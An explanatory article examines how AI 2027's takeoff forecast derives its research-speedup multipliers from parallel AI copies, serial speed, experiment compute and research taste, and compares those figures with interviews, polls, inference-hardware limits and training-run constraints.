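# How much research speedup do many parallel AI copies give? The AI 2027 estimate and its critics

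## What AI 2027 assumes about copies, speed and research progress

AI 2027 is a scenario of how artificial intelligence might develop from mid-2025 to about 2030. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published it in April 2025. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose AI systems first write all of its code, then do all of its research, and less than a year after the first step are far better than people at every kind of mental work. Daniel Kokotajlo was the lead author, and Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen also worked on the project full time. In episode 50 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2026), Lifland said the team wanted the broad course of events to be as plausible as possible, and knew that many of the details were individually unlikely.

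AI 2027 is based on several numerical forecasts, one of which covers "takeoff", the period between an AI that automates coding and a superintelligent one. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimated that this period would last about one year. They assumed that the company would not increase the computing power it uses for training, so all the gains would have to come from better software. The median estimates of how long people would need to complete each stage without AI add up to 118 years.

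The difference between a century and a year comes from an estimate of how much AI speeds up research. A company that has built one AI researcher can run many copies of it at once, each working faster than a person. Kokotajlo and Lifland had to express the resulting speedup as a single number, which depends on how well research can be divided among many workers.

### The milestones

The forecast has four milestones. It assumes the first is reached in March 2027, as in the scenario, and estimates the rest from there.

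| Milestone | What the AI can do | Research speedup | Median time to the next milestone with humans only | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (SC) | The coding work of AI research, as well as the company's best coder, but faster and in many copies | 5x | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no gap at all | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | The whole job of the best human AI researcher, including choosing experiments, again faster and in many copies | 25x | 19 years | July 2027 |
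| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human | 250x | 95 years | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, vastly better than the best human professional | 2,000x | – | April 2028 |

A superintelligent AI researcher is "vastly better" than the best researcher at the company, which means that the ratio between them is the square of the ratio between the best researcher and the median one. If the best researcher is worth three median ones, the AI is worth nine of the best.

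For each gap between milestones, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long human researchers would need to cross it with a fixed supply of chips, then divided by the speedup. Lifland gave AXRP a simplified example in which three years of human work, done five times as fast, takes three-fifths of a year. In the actual simulation, the speedup rises gradually from one milestone's value to the next, which shortens the first gap to about four months.

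The forecast's 80% interval for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100, and its authors later added a disclaimer acknowledging that it relies substantially on intuitive judgment. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which is more detailed and has a slower median takeoff, replaced this forecast in December 2025. The older forecast is still clearer for studying copies, because it gives separate numbers for speed and headcount. In its delayed update for the second quarter of 2026, the AI Futures Project judged that real progress was running at roughly 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace.

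### What the progress multiplier measures

The speedups in the table are values of what Kokotajlo and Lifland call the AI R&D (research and development) progress multiplier. A multiplier of N means that a company whose staff freely use AI to improve their algorithms makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in N weeks without using AI for that purpose. Algorithmic progress here means getting more capability out of the same computing power.

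Kokotajlo and Lifland let each company increase its computing power by perhaps 1% during the comparison, and its largest training run by no more than 1%. Without these limits, the multiplier would mix the effect of better ideas with the effect of buying more chips. The company without AI assistance may still run experiments on AI models and use them to generate training data, but it may not let them propose, rank or carry out experiments.

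The multiplier covers the entire research process, including time spent waiting for experiments to finish, so an AI that wrote code a hundred times faster would have a multiplier well below a hundred. The multiplier also applies only to software progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute about half of current AI progress to growth in training compute, so when the multiplier is high, overall AI progress speeds up by only about half as much.

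The multiplier also compares two companies at one moment, when both face the same remaining problems. A multiplier of 25 does not mean that algorithms will keep improving 25 times as fast as they did in some earlier year, because the easy improvements run out. In the AXRP interview, Lifland gives the extreme case of an AI with a multiplier of a million at a company whose algorithms are already close to the limit of efficiency. That company would make very little progress, though the same AI would transform research today.

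### Thirty times as many, thirty times as fast

An AI qualifies as a superhuman coder only if the company can run 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers, using 5% of its computing power, and each agent on average finishes coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's top coder. A superhuman AI researcher must meet the same two requirements for the whole research job. To illustrate the coding version, Lifland imagines making 30 copies of each person in the human workforce and speeding every copy up thirtyfold. A company should be indifferent between that workforce and the AI.

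The speed in this definition is how fast an agent finishes tasks, which may differ from how fast it thinks. An agent that thinks 100 times as fast as a person but takes three times as many steps would roughly pass. Time spent waiting for experiments does not count against it. One agent may use several copies of the model, for instance by making many attempts in parallel and keeping the best. Kokotajlo and Lifland project that OpenBrain could run 200,000 copies in 2027, which they treat as equivalent to 50,000 agents working at 30 times the speed of the best humans. The 50,000 agents are about 30 times the number of researchers they expect the company to employ, which implies about 1,700 human researchers.

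Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* presented a similar scenario to five AI researchers in March 2024, before AI 2027 existed. In that scenario, each employee had 30 copies that could *think* 30 times as fast as a human. Because every employee was copied, the copies varied in ability, whereas every superhuman AI researcher in AI 2027 is as able as the company's best.

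Thirty times as many agents working thirty times as fast do 900 times as much work per day, but AI 2027 gives this workforce a research progress multiplier of only 25. The multiplier is lower partly because research needs more than labor, and partly because the number of agents and their speed are different quantities.

Serial speed is the rate at which one worker gets through steps that must be done in order, and parallel labor is the number of workers active at the same time. Greater serial speed helps with both sequential and divisible work, while more parallel labor helps only where the work can be divided. For example, two mathematicians can write two proofs side by side, but a second mathematician does little to speed up a single proof whose second half depends on the first. A mathematician who works twice as fast finishes that proof in half the time, and can also write two proofs in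 the time a colleague needs for one.

Research is harder to divide among workers than manufacturing. A second identical car factory doubles output, but Trammell points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that a second research team doing the same work as the first adds almost nothing, because nobody needs the same algorithm twice. Extra researchers help only if someone can find them different useful tasks and then combine the results. N times as many workers therefore make less than N times the progress. This loss is called the parallelization penalty or, in economics, the "stepping on toes" effect, which is the term Davidson and Houlden use in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025).

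A single exponent can express the size of the penalty. Suppose that N times the workers give N^λ times the effective effort. The parallel exponent λ (lambda) is 1 if there is no penalty and 0 if extra workers add nothing. At λ = 0.5, thirty times the workers give

30^0.5 ≈ 5.5

times the effort. To get thirty times the effort at that exponent, a company would need 900 times the workers. A thirtyfold gain in speed would achieve the same with the original staff, as long as the work waits on nobody but them. Combining the two, AI 2027's workforce would supply about 30 × 5.5, or 164 times the original effort, well short of the 900 that simple multiplication suggests.

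The value of 0.5 is only an illustration. A constant λ is also a simplification, because a project may have plenty of work for its tenth researcher but almost none for its ten-thousandth.

### Experiment compute and research taste

More research effort does not speed up progress by the same amount, because new ideas in AI usually need testing. A test means training or running a model on expensive chips, sometimes for days. The computing power available for these tests is called experiment compute, and it is separate from the roughly 5% of the company's computing power that runs the AI researchers. Making researchers more numerous or faster does not add chips for experiments, so each researcher has less experiment compute for every hour of work.

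Kokotajlo and Lifland give the superhuman coder a research speed multiplier of only 5 because writing code is only part of the research. They describe a company where one large training run takes most of the chips and several teams share the rest. Each team does about one small training run a week, with miniature runs in between to find bugs. A superhuman coder would write code perhaps 100 times faster, but the experiments would take as long as before, and people would still have to discuss the results and decide what to try next.

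The gain then comes mostly from using abundant labor to save scarce compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that concentrating chips on the most important project gives a factor of 1.5 to 3, since fast coders can have its next experiment ready almost as soon as the last one ends. Finding smaller versions of experiments might contribute a factor of 1.2 to 2, catching bugs and stopping hopeless runs early another 1.2 to 2, and running more elaborate experiments 1.1 to 1.5. They also apply a factor of 0.8 to 1 because copies of one model share blind spots. Multiplying these factors gives about 5.8, which they lower to 5 and call "just a guess".

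Better research taste is another way to get more from the same chips. Taste is skill at choosing research directions and experiments, and at drawing the right conclusions from the results. Lifland treats it as a multiplier on experiment compute, so a researcher with five times better taste gets five times as much value from the same computing power. Taste is the main difference between the superhuman coder and the superhuman AI researcher, and the forecast's later speedups also depend on it. In a small survey of friends who work or have worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the median answer was that research would go 3.25 times as fast if everyone's taste rose from the company's median to its best. Two jumps of that size multiply to about 10, which is how Kokotajlo and Lifland get from 25x to 250x. A further factor of 8 gives the 2,000x for superintelligence.

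Any error in the multiplier of 25 therefore carries over to the later multipliers. To reach 25, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that a 30-fold increase in speed multiplies progress by 7 and a 30-fold increase in copies multiplies it by a further 3, then correct for how capable the AIs are and how similar they are to each other. The multiplier would be about 8 if the extra copies added nothing, and 250 if they increased progress by the full factor of 30.

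The forecast's dates depend heavily on how much extra copies are worth. AI 2027 estimates that the step from a superhuman to a superintelligent AI researcher takes about four months. With its estimates of how long humans alone would need held fixed, the step would take most of a year if extra copies added nothing, and under two weeks if adding them carried no penalty. The factor of 3 used for the extra copies began as a list of things that more workers might usefully do.

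## How AI 2027 turns 30 times more copies into a threefold gain

To estimate the superhuman AI researcher's multiplier, Kokotajlo and Lifland start with an ordinary human research staff and change one thing at a time. They make everyone 30 times faster, make the staff 30 times larger, and raise everyone to the level of the company's best researcher. Then they lower the estimate because the AIs are nearly identical.

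| Change to the workforce | Effect on research speed | 90% interval | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone works 30 times as fast | × 7 | none given | Polls about having less compute |
| 30 times as many workers | × 3 | 1.5 to 6 | Brainstorming |
| Everyone is as good as the best | × 2.5 | 1.25 to 5 | Survey of eight researchers |
| The workers are nearly alike | × 0.49 | 0.25 to 0.95 | A guess |
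| All four together | × 26 | 8 to 139 | Simulation |

Kokotajlo and Lifland give only a range for the fourth effect. The geometric mean of that range is 0.49, so multiplying the four effects gives 7 × 3 × 2.5 × 0.49, or about 26. They settle on 25 after comparing this result with one based on interviews.

### Thirty times the speed

Staff who work 30 times as fast have a thirtieth as much experiment compute for each hour of work. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore estimate how fast an ordinary company would progress with a thirtieth of its chips, then multiply that rate by 30.

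AI 2027 draws on two informal polls of machine learning researchers. On Twitter, 185 people estimated how much faster their research would go with ten times as much compute. About 26% said less than 1.2 times as fast and 37% said more than twice as fast, so the median lay in between, toward the upper end. But the calculation depends on the effect of having less compute, which only the second poll covered. In that poll, AI safety researchers on Slack estimated how fast their research would go with a tenth of the compute. Five replies gave six estimates, because one person gave separate figures for theoretical research, which would not slow down, and empirical research, which would run at half speed. The lowest estimate was 20% of the normal pace and the median was 60%.

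Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the 60% to 40%. They thought the Slack respondents' work needed less compute than the Twitter respondents' work, which might itself need less than research at a leading AI company. The direction of this adjustment is reasonable, but its size is a guess. If they had kept the poll's own median, running 30 times faster would have contributed a factor of 14 instead of 7, and the final multiplier would have been above 50.

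Getting from a tenfold cut in compute to a thirtyfold one takes a further assumption. If every tenfold cut leaves 40% of the previous pace, a thirtyfold cut leaves

0.4^(log₁₀ 30) ≈ 0.26

of it. Kokotajlo and Lifland print this formula in a footnote but give the result as 0.22. With 0.26, the gain from speed is 7.7 instead of 6.6, which they round to 7, and the final multiplier is about 29 instead of 26. The slip is small next to the other uncertainties.

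The formula also assumes that compute matters equally at every scale, but the Slack respondents didn't think so. Their median estimate for ten times more compute was a speedup of only 1.18. Under a constant power law, a tenth of the compute would then leave them at 85% of their normal pace, but they estimated 60%. Losing compute apparently affects their pace more than gaining it does. If the loss keeps getting steeper between a tenth and a thirtieth of the compute, the gain from speed would be below 7.7, so 7 is not obviously too low.

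After making the estimate, Kokotajlo and Lifland remembered that AIs do not sleep, so a worker who is 30 times as fast might count as 60 or 100 times as fast. Lifland would raise the 7 to about 10 for this reason. Kokotajlo would keep it at 7, because working around the clock is less useful than thinking faster, and because the poll was about a tenfold cut and he did not want to extrapolate too far from it.

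As a power law, the 7 means that progress grows with speed to the power of 0.57, since 30^0.57 ≈ 7.

### Thirty times the headcount

Kokotajlo and Lifland had no poll about extra workers. They assumed that experiment compute would be the bottleneck by this point and considered how a much larger staff could relieve it. Some workers could watch experiments as they run, debate the results, and stop each run once starting the next would be more valuable. The company could put 30 times as much thought into designing each experiment, so that it has no bugs or confounders and tests the right hypothesis. It could also analyze the results more carefully before choosing what to do next, and quickly pursue work that needs few compute-heavy experiments, such as machine learning theory, evaluations, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

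These are plausible uses of labor, but AI 2027 does not calculate the factor of 3 from them. Scott Alexander, who worked on the scenario, describes part of the case for a speedup as "armchair attempts to enumerate possibilities" in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. The wide interval reflects the same uncertainty. With the other factors at their central values, a gain of 1.5 from the extra copies would make the total 13, and a gain of 6 would make it 52.

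A threefold gain from thirty times the workers corresponds to an exponent of 0.32. Over the interval from 1.5 to 6, the exponent ranges from 0.12 to 0.53. These exponents describe how much faster progress becomes once the extra effort has run into a shortage of chips, whereas the parallel exponent λ describes how much effective effort the extra workers supply. Even workers who coordinated perfectly would add little at a company where every experiment had to wait for hardware.

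The gain from speed offers a way to separate the two effects. Making each person 30 times faster creates no coordination problems, yet it multiplies progress by only 7, because compute becomes scarce. If 30 times as many people were as useful as the same people working 30 times as fast, they would also multiply progress by 7. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect them to multiply it by 3, and

7^0.56 ≈ 3

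so their numbers imply a λ of about 0.56. On this reading, 30 times the workers supply about 7 times the effective effort, and the chip shortage turns that into a threefold gain. The interval for the copies gives a λ anywhere from 0.21 to 0.92.

This calculation assumes that compute is equally limiting before and after the staff grows. But the extra workers join a staff that is already 30 times faster, so chips are scarcer relative to labor. If each increase in labor helps less than the one before, as the Slack answers suggest, then part of the gap between 3 and 7 also comes from compute, and λ is higher than 0.56. Separating the two effects matters when comparing AI 2027 with forecasts that state an exponent for labor alone. It also matters because better teamwork among the AIs could raise λ but would not supply more chips.

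### Better researchers who are nearly alike

The factor of 2.5 for quality comes from the same survey of friends at OpenAI and Google DeepMind that supplied the estimate for research taste. Eight people estimated how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher rather than its median one. Kokotajlo and Lifland had expected about 4, but the median answer was 6.25. Since a real company already employs some of its best people, Kokotajlo and Lifland credit the AIs with half of this gain on a logarithmic scale, which is the square root of 6.25, or 2.5.

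The last adjustment is for lost diversity, since copies of one model may all miss something that a human colleague would notice. Kokotajlo and Lifland "wildly guess" that this multiplies research speed by 0.28 to 0.95, though their table gives 0.25 as the lower end. By definition, a superhuman AI researcher already has enough variety of expertise to match the company's other top researchers, so the discount is for whatever similarity remains. For the superhuman coder, they had used a much milder multiplier of 0.8 to 1.

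The discount applies to the whole AI workforce, including the copies that replace the original staff. But similarity probably matters more as numbers grow, because a thirtieth copy with the same ideas as the other 29 would contribute less than a thirtieth person. If the entire discount were applied to the extra copies, their gain would fall from 3 to about 1.5. Experiments with groups of AI agents can partly test how alike the copies would be in practice.

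### The estimate of 417

Kokotajlo and Lifland also tried extending the list of gains that had given them 5x for the superhuman coder. They multiplied that 5 by 1.5 to 3 for each of three further gains: more flexible priorities, debugging experiments and stopping them early, and using smaller experiments. They then multiplied by 1.1 to 1.5 for more elaborate experiments and subtracted up to 70% for similarity between the AIs. Research taste added two more factors, 1.5 to 5 because each AI is better and 2 to 8 because there are so many of them. The result was a multiplier of 417, with a 90% interval of 130 to 1,900.

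Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote that the product of the gains in the longer list "feels too high" and relied on their other estimates. Overlap between the items is a likely reason. For example, a company that chooses better experiments has fewer bad ones to stop early, so multiplying both gains counts some of the saved compute twice. But the 26x estimate is also a product of separately judged factors, and the two estimates differ on how much extra copies help. In the longer list, having many AIs improves research taste alone by a factor of about 4, the geometric mean of 2 and 8. In the estimate Kokotajlo and Lifland preferred, the extra copies add only a factor of 3 in total.

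### What five researchers expected

The remaining estimate uses the Forethought interviews, in which five current or former employees of leading AI companies imagined a company with 30 fast copies of each employee. In this scenario, compute for research keeps growing at its recent rate, and the copies run on additional chips. The interviewees first considered a project they had worked on, then how long the company would need to make several years' worth of AI progress.

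| Researcher | Speedup of a past project | Speedup of overall AI progress | Gain from better use of people and chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5x | 1.5x over 3 years' worth of progress, 3x over 30 | 1.2x |
| 2 | 2x to 10x | 3.3x over 5 years' worth | About as large as removing all bugs (1.5x to 2x) |
| 3 | 8x to 11x, possibly much more | 20x over 60 years' worth | 10x to 100x |
| 4 | 10x | 10x over 3 years' worth, about 3x over 10 | Little |
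| 5 | No estimate | 3x over 3 years' worth, 5x to 10x over 10 | 1.05x |

Most of them thought the time needed to run experiments would be the main limit. One said that experiments at their company already had to wait for chips, so more labor would not bring an enormous speedup. Smaller experiments could only partly get around the shortage, because some methods work only on large models. For instance, training on human feedback may do nothing for GPT-2, although it works on GPT-3 and GPT-4.

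The interviewees disagreed about how much extra thinking could help. One believed that people already choose experiments well and that noisy results limit how much better anyone could do. Another thought a few experiments were worth far more than the rest, so a company with abundant labor might find more of them. Forethought quotes a researcher who doubted that more workers would mean proportionally more projects, since the work might be hard to divide and everyone would have to review everyone else's code. But one interviewee expected an AI company to avoid many of the coordination problems of human companies, where executives can become bottlenecks and departments pursue their own goals. That interviewee still suspected that most progress comes from exceptional experiments that companies run anyway.

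Five people with relevant experience disagreed widely about what better allocation of people and chips could achieve. Their estimates, in the table's last column, range from a 5% gain to a hundredfold one. Anyone judging what a huge AI workforce could accomplish needs some view on this.

### Do the estimates agree?

Kokotajlo and Lifland take the geometric mean of the interviewees' estimates of the speedup in overall AI progress, which is about 5x. They double this to get the speedup in software progress alone, then multiply by 2.5 to account for the copies matching the best employees instead of ordinary ones. Their simulation then gives 24x, with a 90% interval of 5 to 112. They were surprised that this was so close to 26, and chose 25 as their forecast.

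The two estimates agree less closely than they seem to, because AI 2027 applies the diversity discount to only one of them. The discount belongs in both, since making every worker a copy of the best employee removes the variety that copying the whole staff would preserve. With it, the interviews give a multiplier of about 12. The gap is similar without any adjustment for quality or diversity. The polls and brainstorming then imply that a workforce 30 times as fast and 30 times as large makes software progress 7 × 3 = 21 times as fast, while the interviews imply 10 times. Given how uncertain these numbers are, a factor of two is still fairly good agreement, but it does not support a figure as specific as 25.

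The estimates are also not fully independent. Both include the factor of 2.5 for researcher quality, so if the eight survey respondents had overestimated it twofold, both results would be double what they should be and would still match just as well. Lifland also gave feedback on the interview report, which came out a month before AI 2027, so he may have known its findings when he and Kokotajlo estimated the gain from the extra copies.

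The interviews provide a rough check on the factor of 3, and they suggest a lower number. If speed and copies together make software progress 10 times as fast, and speed alone accounts for a factor of 7, the copies contribute only a factor of 1.4, just below the bottom of AI 2027's interval. Even when the answers are doubled, every answer from two of the five researchers is below the 7x that AI 2027 attributes to speed alone, and two others gave an answer below it for one of the periods they considered. However, the researchers were thinking about several years of progress, during which the easy improvements would run out. AI 2027's multiplier leaves that effect out, so their answers probably understate the multiplier. They may also have expected less than 7x from speed, which would leave more for the copies.

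### How much weight polls can bear

The samples are so small that one answer can noticeably change the average. Without the researcher who expected a 20x speedup, the interview average falls from 5x to 3.5x. Forethought found its interviewees through professional networks and thinks they mostly represent researchers who expect fast progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed their friends, who may also expect fast progress.

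Larger samples would not stop the estimates from depending on how the questions are worded. The interviewees also estimated individual gains, such as bug-free experiments or better experiment design, and when Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied these, they got an average of 14x, nearly three times the speedup the same people had given directly. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which introduced the AI Futures Project's newer model, cites a 2023 survey of AI academics with the same weakness. The academics' median forecast for human-level AI was 2047 or 2116, depending on how the question defined it.

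Many researchers have had to work with more or less compute than they were used to, so they have some basis for predicting how a tenfold cut would affect them. Nobody has worked at a company with 30 fast copies of each employee, so their answers about copies deserve less trust than their answers about compute. Both deserve more trust than a number that comes from brainstorming. Together, the polls and interviews are decent evidence that 900 times the labor would speed up research by far less than 900 times, mainly because there would be too few chips. They give little evidence of whether the extra copies contribute a factor of 1.5 or 6.

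Forecasters disagree about even a modest speedup. METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, about a possible threefold acceleration of AI progress. The experts thought that if a panel of their peers agreed that AI could replace human researchers, such an acceleration was more likely than not. Some of the superforecasters were much more skeptical. Better data have been slow to arrive. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the effect of AI capabilities on research effort as the hardest link in its model to measure, and the productivity figures it cites for that link are self-reported.

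A different hypothetical may be easier to judge. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland imagine a company with the normal amount of compute but a fiftieth of the normal time to use it, and a fifth as many researchers, none better than today's median. Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that a normal company would make progress at least ten times as fast. If so, a company whose researchers are 50 times as fast, 50 times as numerous and all world-class should outpace a normal one by a similar factor. Greenblatt's best guess is a speedup of about 20 times.

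The argument assumes that today's AI companies don't happen to have about as much labor as their chips can use. If they do, adding labor would help little even though removing it would hurt a lot, just as a wheat farmer would lose most of the crop with a hundredth of the usual water but gain little from a hundred times as much. Greenblatt doubts that companies are in this position, because the compute available for AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 and labor still matters. To allow for the parallelization penalty, he makes the slow company's staff only 5 times smaller but the fast company's 50 times larger.

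Greenblatt's estimate of 20x assumes that the AIs have overcome their lack of diversity. On the same assumption, AI 2027's exponents for speed and copies and its factor of 2.5 for quality would give this workforce a speedup of about 80x. Greenblatt expects about a quarter of that speedup, though he accepts that automating research would accelerate it a great deal.

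## What running each copy faster can and cannot speed up

The estimates so far assume that each AI researcher works 30 or 50 times as fast as a person. That speed depends on how quickly chips can produce text. A language model writes in tokens, pieces of text a little shorter than a word on average, and normally has to finish one before starting the next. A single copy can think only as fast as it can produce tokens, however many chips a company owns.

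### From 400 tokens per second to 30 times human speed

Kokotajlo and Lifland project that each of OpenBrain's 200,000 copies would produce about 400 tokens per second, but they don't show how they get from those figures to 50,000 agents at 30 times human speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* equates 230 tokens per second with roughly 20 times human thinking speed, so 400 would be about 35 times.

By that measure, the 200,000 copies do as much thinking as 7 million people, while 50,000 agents at 30 times human speed do the work of 1.5 million. The conversion discounts nearly four-fifths of the raw thinking. Part of the discount presumably accounts for AIs needing more steps than a top researcher, and part for copies working on the same task, since each agent consists of four copies.

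Part of an agent's speed may therefore come from parallel work. Suppose a single copy thinks 35 times as fast as a person but takes three times as many steps, so it finishes tasks about 12 times as fast. To reach the assumed 30 times human speed, an agent made of four copies would have to work 2.6 times as fast as one copy. With a parallel exponent of 0.5, four copies work only twice as fast as one, and the agent reaches 23 times human speed. If research is hard to divide, both the assumed speed and the assumed value of extra agents may be too high.

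Ryan Greenblatt's figure of 50 rests on different assumptions. In a footnote to the slow-company comparison, Greenblatt and Lifland explain that it includes a factor of 3 because AIs work around the clock. Hour for hour, these AI researchers are about 17 times as fast as people. The comparable figure in AI 2027 is 30, which doesn't count the extra hours AIs work on nights and weekends. The 17 also includes gains from coordination, since an AI can share its working state with weaker models and have them do parts of a task. Greenblatt adds that the first AI researchers might be fewer and slower than this if they need a lot of computing to think well, but expects their number and speed to rise quickly.

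None of these figures includes the time that researchers spend waiting for experiments.

### Trading copies for speed

A company can use the same chips to run many slow copies or a few fast ones. To produce a token, the chips have to read the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, from memory. They can read the weights once for a whole batch of copies, so larger batches take less chip time per token. But the chips also have to read each copy's own record of the text it is working on, so every copy waits longer for its next token as the batch grows.

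AI 2027 calculates two extremes for 1,000 of the chips it expects in 2027, running a model with 10 trillion parameters. If each chip holds the whole model and uses its spare memory to hold the text of as many copies as possible, the chips can serve 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second each. If each group of ten chips shares one model and serves only ten copies, the chips can serve 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second each. The table compares these with the mix of speed and copies that AI 2027 projects for early 2027, scaled to the same number of chips. Its last column applies the exponents implied by Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimates, 0.57 for speed and 0.32 for copies.

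| Use of 1,000 chips | Copies | Tokens per second, each | Tokens per second, total | Relative research speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As many copies as possible | 440,000 | 45 | 20 million | 1 |
| AI 2027's mix for early 2027 | 75,000 | 230 | 17 million | 1.4 |
| Very fast copies | 1,000 | 1,350 | 1.4 million | 1 |

Making the copies 30 times faster reduces total output by more than nine-tenths. By these exponents, though, the two extremes are worth about the same, and a mix of speed and numbers is better than either. Doubling the speed is worthwhile as long as the company keeps at least 30% of its copies. These estimates are rough, because the exponents come from thirtyfold changes and the table applies one of them to a 440-fold change. AI 2027 based its mix on what it calls naive speculation that the company would value copies and speed about equally. It expects a shift toward speed in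 2028, as extra copies become less useful.

The middle row also assumes that several chips can share a model without losing much time to communication. AI 2027 did not fully model this cost but was fairly confident that it would change little. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, found that on ordinary AI chips it matters more than the speed of memory. Chips that share a model have to exchange results several times in each of its layers. With G chips, the time per token is roughly

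a(√G − 1) + b/G

where b/G is the time needed to read the weights and a(√G − 1) is the delay from communication. Adding chips shrinks one term and increases the other. Past some number of chips, the model gets slower, so each combination of model and hardware has a top speed that no budget can exceed.

Approaching that speed takes a lot of hardware. For GPT-4 on Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023 and 2024, Erdil puts the maximum at 106 tokens per second, with 460 chips serving a single copy. In a more efficient arrangement, 100 chips serve 213 copies at 61 tokens per second each. Running each copy 1.7 times as fast therefore takes more than 500 times as much hardware per token.

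Larger models are also slower. Erdil's rule of thumb is that time per token grows with the square root of the parameter count, at least for models that use every parameter for every token. Erdil estimates a maximum of 122 tokens per second for Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters. By the same rule, a model with 10 trillion parameters would generate about 25 tokens per second on H100s, a ninth of what AI 2027 projects for early 2027. Each new generation of Nvidia chips has raised speed by only about 25% at a given cost per token. AI 2027 assumes a new chip with 200 times the memory bandwidth of an H100, and better algorithms that shrink the model to 2 trillion parameters by the end of 2027.

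Software can turn some parallel computing into speed. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them in a single pass, keeping those that meet a statistical test. Erdil estimates that this doubles the speed of the large Llama model at about the same cost, and the maximum of 122 already includes this gain.

### How fast the models of 2026 work

Specialized chips have already exceeded AI 2027's projected speed. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) introduced a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's most intelligent model, that generates up to 750 tokens per second. That is up to 14 times the standard speed, and about 65 times human thinking speed by AI 2027's conversion. It runs on Cerebras chips, each made from an entire silicon wafer with memory beside the computing cores. Cerebras (2026) says this version is no smaller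 or less precise than the standard one.

Running hundreds of thousands of copies at that speed would be much harder. Each wafer holds only 44 gigabytes of this fast memory. AI 2027's 10-trillion-parameter model would take up 5,000 gigabytes, or 114 wafers, before storing any of the text it was working on. At AI 2027's estimate of $2 million to $3 million per wafer, one instance of the model would cost at least $230 million, though several copies could share it. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected such chips to serve only a small group of AIs, at up to 2,000 tokens per second. OpenAI offered the fast mode to selected customers and planned to expand access as capacity grew.

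Ordinary service is much slower. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measured at most 69 tokens per second for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026. Claude Opus 5 produces about 53, or roughly 130 in its fast mode, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. The standard speeds are five or six times human thinking speed, and between a quarter and a third of what AI 2027 projects for early 2027. These standard speeds reflect what providers choose to sell, but an AI company could pay for faster service for its own research.

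Tokens per second also overstate how soon a model finishes its work, because the most capable models reason at length before answering. On Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* in November 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 for intelligence and took 37 minutes per task, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 12 and took 1.6 minutes. Claude Fable 5.2 had the two highest scores, both on its highest effort settings, and the four quickest entries were all models on low effort. A company can use faster chips to finish tasks sooner or to let its models reason longer in the same time, but AI 2027's workforce has to be both very fast and as good as the best researchers.

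Agents also spend much of their time on work other than generating text, such as running the code they have written. Cerebras reports that the fast version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed a sample of professional tasks 5.6 times as fast as the standard version, and difficult exam questions 6.9 times as fast. If it generated tokens 14 times as fast throughout, then about 12% of the original time on the professional tasks went to steps that the new chips did not speed up. Cerebras made these measurements itself, but it has no reason to understate the speedup from its own product. For an agent to work at 30 or 50 times human speed, the tools it uses would have to become faster too.

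### Training runs

The most capable models take months to train. In AI 2027, Agent-3 trains from March to August 2027 and Agent-4 from August to December. To AI researchers that think 30 times as fast as humans, a four-month training run would feel like ten years. They could plan the run better, but the chips would not do calculations any faster.

Greenblatt and Lifland make the same point about their company with AIs 50 times as fast as people. Five years of the AIs' time is a tenth of a calendar year. To finish in that time, a training run that takes five years on 50,000 chips would need 2.5 million chips, and the work would have to divide well among them.

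AI 2027 avoids much of the wait by having no large pre-training runs in 2027. Pre-training is the long first phase, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. OpenBrain instead keeps training the large model it built in 2026, so it can add new methods along the way.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether training time could stop AI progress from accelerating. If each generation of AIs can design only a somewhat better successor, and each successor takes months to train, then training time limits how fast AI can improve. Forethought suggests ways around this, including better tools and instructions for existing models, shorter periods of additional training, and direct changes to parts of a trained model.

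Companies could also make the training runs shorter. Suppose a run takes two months and researchers make training 30 times as efficient. They could use a factor of 3 to cut the run to about 20 days and the other factor of 10 to train a more powerful model. If every run is shorter than the last, the cycle can keep speeding up. Forethought therefore concludes that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

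Efficiency gains used to shorten training runs can't also be used to make the model more capable. In Forethought's example, shortening runs uses about a third of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. Forethought acknowledges that companies may not be able to keep shortening runs while also making enough progress to sustain an explosion. Training time matters less for the AI R&D progress multiplier, because researchers can discover better algorithms during a run. It mostly determines how long they wait before those discoveries give them better AIs to work with.

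### Experiments that depend on one another

Experiments can delay discoveries when each result determines what to test next. Ten one-week experiments run in sequence take at least ten weeks, however quickly the researchers think. Extra copies could prepare a follow-up for every likely result, or run several follow-ups at once and discard most of them, but the discarded runs take up computing time. Waiting for data from outside the company, such as examples that people have to write or grade, can cause similar delays, though Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI-generated data to ease this problem.

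AI 2027 partly accounts for this in how OpenBrain divides its computing power. Experiments use 6% of it in 2026 and 35% by the end of 2027, while the share that runs AI researchers rises only from 4% to 6%. According to AI 2027, running more AI researchers than that would only give the company more than its experiments could keep busy.

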